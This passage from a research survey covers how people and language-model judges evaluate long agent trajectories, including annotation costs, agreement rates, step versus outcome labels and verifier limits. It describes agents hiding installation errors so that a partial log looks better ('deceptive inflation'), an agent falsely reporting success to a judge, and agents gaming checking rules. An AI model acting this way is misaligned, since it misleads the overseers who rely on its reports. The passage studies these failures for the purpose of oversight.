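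Comparisons can also replace the verifier in group scoring. *ArenaRL* (2026) ranks the trajectories in a group by comparing them in pairs, for open-ended tasks where scores given to individual trajectories are unstable. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for a group of 8 and 120 for a group of 16, so the paper also tests tournaments that need fewer comparisons. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) provides a benchmark of paired tool-using trajectories for testing whether reward models can pick the better trajectory in each pair.

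Other researchers compare single decisions. *MATRIX* (2025) trains an agent on 11,000 pairs of alternative actions. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses 1,150 pairs, in which the actions average about 70 tokens each and follow a shared history of about 3,340 tokens. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) finds such pairs by aligning a successful run with a failed one to see where they diverge. The shared history has to match what the agent will see in use. When a first version of the training pairs left out part of the agent's usual instructions, the agent's performance fell.

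These pairs resemble the ones Wilson and colleagues proposed in 2012, in which two short runs start from the same state. A shared start is easy to arrange with text, though a coding agent also needs an identical copy of its files. But a single tool call rarely finishes the task, so whoever labels the pair must judge what each action will lead to. Regret and partial return can therefore disagree again. If the label is based on whether the run succeeded, it also reflects what the agent did afterwards. If an agent made the better choice at turn 10 but a fatal mistake at turn 30, its choice at turn 10 would be marked as the worse one.

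## Can anyone judge a trajectory that takes hours?

The people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues needed 3 to 5 seconds per pair. Agents now attempt far longer work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more. METR also warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

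Those hours are human working time. The agent may finish much sooner, and reading its transcript may take more or less time than doing the task. The 40-turn coding run described earlier has 46,000 tokens, or about 34,500 words if four tokens make three words. Reading all of it at 240 words a minute takes 2.4 hours. Reading only the agent's own 6,000 tokens takes 19 minutes, but the reader then has to trust the agent's account of what its tools returned.

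### How long people take, and how far they agree

*TRAIL* (2025) is a collection of agent runs with labelled errors. One person took about 30 minutes to mark up a run on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and 40 minutes for a run on SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems. Four rounds of checking raised the totals to about 110 minutes for GAIA and 120 for SWE-Bench. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that this work costs an average of $38 per run at $20 an hour.

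Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counsel* that an experienced engineer should need about an hour to solve one of the software problems. Judging a run therefore took twice as long as doing the task by hand, though most of that time went on repeated checks. Pisupati and colleagues made judging easier by asking three data scientists to check only the errors a language model had already flagged. This still took about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 minutes for a coding run.

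How far people agree depends on the question. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts judged whether agents had completed tasks in a web browser. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) asked the same about longer tasks that involve several computer programs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked 22 computer science students a harder question about failed runs, which averaged 156 steps. The students had to identify which step introduced the decisive error and which of the agents working together was responsible.

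| Question | Study | How often two people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run succeed? | Lù and colleagues | 89.3% |
| Did the run complete the whole task? | *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | 89.2% to 98.6% |
| Which agent was responsible? | Zhang and colleagues | 66.1% |
| Which step was decisive, to within five steps? | Zhang and colleagues | 50.3% |
| Exactly which step was decisive? | Zhang and colleagues | 40.3% |

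Two people who picked steps at random from a 156-step run would agree less than 1% of the time, so the students clearly agreed more often than chance would predict. But 38.1% of the pairs of answers were more than 20 steps apart.

Other studies report better agreement on steps. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked the critical error in long, code-heavy runs and reached a kappa of 0.674, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people labelled each failed run of a coding agent, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.94. But in both studies, a language model had proposed labels before the people started. Zhang and colleagues' students got only neutral summaries from a model, with no suggestion of where the error was. The proposed labels may have helped people find the right step, or may only have led them to pick the same step, whether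 or not it was right. We can't tell which by comparing the agreement figures, because the three studies used different runs.

### Judging only the outcome

People agree most about whether a run succeeded, and often a program can check this without them. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, distinguished two kinds of mistake in a model's solution. *Final-answer error* is a wrong answer, and *trace error* is a wrong step, whether or not the answer is right. They found that feedback on answers alone reduced final-answer error efficiently, but reducing trace error took feedback on the steps, or some approximation of it. They advised judging outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and judging the process otherwise.

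For agents, such a measure can be hard to write. Lù and colleagues compared the checking rules of five web benchmarks with experts' verdicts. When the rules accepted a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence that named the park.

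Errors like this can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks, experts judged that an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded 42.3% of the time and one based on Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. Under the rules, the rates were 25.6% and 29.5%. An agent trained on these rules would get no reward for 44% of its real successes, and would learn to phrase its answers to match the rules.

A correct result can also hide a bad process. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 96 supposedly failed runs and found one where the final answer was correct and only the procedure was at fault. Lù and colleagues asked their experts a separate question about side effects, because an agent that buys the right product along with several others may have completed its task but still done something the user wouldn't want.

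### Labelling each step

The best-known evidence for step labels comes from mathematics. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark whether each step of a model's solution was correct. They trained a *process reward model* to predict these marks and used it to choose among candidate solutions. According to *TextualVerifier* (2025), this method reached 78.2% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome labels at about 8%.

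Lightman and colleagues needed far more labels than people could provide to compare the two kinds fairly, so they used a large process reward model instead of human labellers. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained smaller reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label: the large model's rating of each step, its rating of the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. Step labels worked clearly better than the other two at every amount of data. The large model's whole-solution labels were also noticeably better than answer checks, because a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right answer. Part of the step labels' advantage over answer checks therefore came from greater accuracy, but they also did better than whole-solution labels from the same model.

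An agent's action, unlike most steps in a proof, often isn't right or wrong on its own. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the action's correctness has to be estimated from what eventually happens. Opening the wrong file does little harm if the agent notices and closes it. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined the decisive error as the earliest one that contributes to the failure and isn't repaired later. To apply this definition, a person has to read to the end of the run.

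In one of their examples, an agent planning a trip recorded the nightly price of lodging as the price for two nights. It later checked the plan several times and corrected a separate mistake in the budget for food and activities, but it never fixed the lodging total. At least 48 steps followed the decisive error in half of the runs, and more than 100 steps followed it in 28.4% of them. Step labels give the learner more information than an outcome label, but they don't reduce how much the labeller has to read on runs like these.

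A model that has learned to score steps can score any number of them, but a policy trained on those scores can exploit the model's mistakes, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* avoids a learned judge by having a program check each step against a declared format for its inputs and outputs. This check catches malformed steps, but it can miss a wrong value in the right format, such as a nightly price recorded as a two-night total.

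### When outcome labels are enough in theory

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) challenge the assumption that learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder than learning from step-by-step rewards. They consider a fixed dataset of runs, each labelled only with its total reward. Their method finds a reward function whose sum over each run matches that run's total, uses it to fill in the missing reward for each step, and passes the result to an ordinary offline learning method.

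The difficulty is that the sums match on runs of the old policy $\mu$, which collected the data, while the learner needs to evaluate a new policy $\pi$. The obvious way to measure how much the two differ is the largest ratio of their probabilities for any whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues show that a much smaller number is enough, the largest ratio for any single state and action:

$$C = \max_{t,\,s,\,a} \frac{P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)}{P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \mu)}$$

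Suppose a task has 40 steps with two options at each, and the state records only which step it is. The old policy chooses at random, and the new one always takes the first option. The new policy takes that option twice as often as the old one, so $C = 2$. The ratio for the whole trajectory is $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion.

With $N$ runs of $H$ steps each and $|\mathcal{R}|$ candidate reward functions, the error in the estimated return of any policy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

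$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

This is consistent with the earlier point that a sum can't show how to divide reward among its steps, because many wrong divisions do no harm. Suppose a task has two steps, where the first is $a$ or $a'$ and the second is $b$ or $b'$, and the old policy tries all four combinations. If the learned reward is 1 too high for $a$ and 1 too low for $b$, the errors cancel in the run $ab$. But the total is 1 too high for $ab'$ and 1 too low for $a'b$, so the data rule this mistake out. The only errors the data can't rule out are those that add the same amount to the rewards for $a$ and $a'$ and subtract it from the rewards for $b$ and $b'$. These errors can make the learned reward for every single step wrong, but they cancel in every run, so every policy's return is still right.

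The argument requires trajectories with different beginnings and endings to pass through the same state. In the token view of a language model, this never happens, because the state contains every earlier choice. If the state in the 40-step example recorded all previous choices, $C$ would rise from 2 to $2^{40}$, and the advantage over the trajectory ratio would vanish. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for DPO on tokens. The same is true of an agent whose state is its whole transcript. Such an agent may still learn from outcomes, since a network can treat similar transcripts alike, but this bound doesn't account for that.

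The other assumptions are also hard to meet in long tasks. The label must equal the true total, which the Maine example shows is hard to guarantee, and one of the candidate reward functions must be correct. Jia and colleagues also extend the result to comparisons of whole trajectories, but the bound then has an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of returns. Even with exact labels, "no harder" means no harder apart from powers of $H$. When each run is ten times as long, the bound requires a thousand times as many runs for the same guarantee. Jia and colleagues suspect that any advantage of step labels in practice comes from the learning algorithms, but their theorem does not rule out a large advantage at realistic amounts of data.

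They also analyse a way to label steps without people, by scoring each step by the average outcome of several rollouts from it, as in backgammon. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any policy can be used as a reward, because maximising it leads to the same best policy as the true reward. Using the value of an action, $Q$, as the reward may lead to a worse policy. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.6 now and nothing later, and another gives nothing now and 0.5 at the next step. The first is better, but if $Q$ is the reward, the second gives 0.5 at each of the two steps. The agent then prefers the second option, because its total is 1 and the first option's is 0.6.

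These rollouts take a lot of computation on long tasks. Labeling a single run with eight continuations from each of 40 steps takes 320 partial runs, equivalent to about 160 complete ones. The program must also be able to restore the environment to its state at each step.

### Models as judges

The remaining option is to have a language model judge the transcript. Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges on 1,302 runs of web agents, each labelled by an expert. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge called successful were failures. The judge with the highest precision, based on GPT-4o, recognised 83.1% of the real successes.

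Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 83% of successful runs and 15% of failed ones. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, 70% of the accepted runs are real successes. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, as it might on longer tasks, the figure falls to 38%, and an agent trained to imitate the accepted runs would learn mostly from failures.

The judges often accepted the agent's account too readily. In one run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and passed the run. In another, the user had asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge described a completed purchase. A judge based on the smaller GPT-4o mini was almost useless for detecting side effects, since more than nine in ten of its warnings were false.

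These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. Pisupati and colleagues tested newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on a different task. Each judge read a run one step at a time, without seeing later steps, and flagged errors. People who had seen the whole run agreed with the strongest judge about where an error occurred roughly 88% of the time, but accepted its explanation only about 65% of the time. They reviewed only what the judges had flagged, so these figures don't include errors that every judge missed.

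Finding the one decisive error in a long run is harder. When Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the complete log in a single prompt, it named the right step 7.6% of the time. In their own method, the model summarises the log in sections and uses the summaries to pick suspicious steps. It then rereads the original text of those steps, along with any earlier instruction that might already have contained the mistake, which raised accuracy to 24.1%. On the full set of runs, they tested every method with the same model, and a stronger one might do better. They measured accuracy against labels that two experts had to settle whenever the original annotators disagreed.

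Tests can be designed to catch judges that are too easily convinced. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), professional annotators wrote pairs of computer tasks that differ in one small respect and recorded themselves doing both, which produced 850 runs and 166 hours of video. Doing one task when the instructions describe the other counts as a failure, but a judge that only checks whether the work looks competent would pass it too.

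A judge may also get better at finding errors when its training includes no step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge to reason in writing and then predict whether a solution is correct, and rewards only the prediction. Accurate checks of the steps make a correct prediction more likely, so the training also reinforces those checks. Jia and colleagues' theorem supports the same hope for training the agent.

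### When the judge sees only part of the run

A person who reads only a summary doesn't judge the full trajectory, and neither does a model that believes the agent's claims. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an agent learns from such judgements. In their main example, an agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add code to the command to suppress error messages. If the installation then fails, the user loses a further 1.

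The person sees only the log. If the agent hides a failure, the log shows the driver and nothing else, exactly as if the agent had stopped. Suppose the person thinks these two explanations are equally likely. The silent log then looks worth the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True average return | Return as it appears to the person |
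|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

An agent trained on this person's comparisons will learn to hide errors, even without any intention to deceive, because a visible failure looks worth −4 to the person and a silent log −2. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. In this example, it stops only if the person is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

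Suspicion can also lead the agent to make a bad choice. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. If the person is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping looks worth −4.4 to them, while trying and logging the likely error looks worth −2.5. The agent will therefore attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this behaviour *overjustification*. With less suspicion, the agent goes back to hiding errors, and no fixed level of suspicion makes it stop after the driver.

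The person misjudges the agent when their belief about how it behaves doesn't match its actual behaviour. Someone who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the log would judge each policy correctly on average. In practice, the policy changes throughout training, and the person learns about it mostly from the same incomplete logs.

One remedy is to build the person's beliefs into the preference model, so that a choice between two logs is treated as a choice between what the person thought had happened in each. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which ordinary training had led to the wrong policy. The corrected method found the right policy in three. It failed in the fourth, the case in the table, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The comparisons reveal only the average value of those two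 kinds of success, so a reward that strongly favours suppression fits them perfectly. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

The method also requires knowing what the person believes. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns, provided the comparisons leave no such ambiguity. They suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that matter to them, because nobody forms a belief about every file on a computer. Someone would first have to identify those features.

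The person could also question the agent about what happened. This helps only if the answers are honest, and the web agent that claimed to have applied its filter shows how a false statement can mislead a judge. Lang and colleagues leave this problem out of their analysis by assuming that what the person sees depends on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions.

A more direct remedy is to show people more of the trajectory. If the software recorded every command and its result where the agent couldn't alter them, a hidden failure would no longer look like stopping, but someone would still have to read the record. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few slow judgements based on the full record with many quick ones based on part of it. With 100 hours of reading time, a team could read about 40 runs like the 40-turn coding task in full, or only the agent's own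 words in about 320 such runs.
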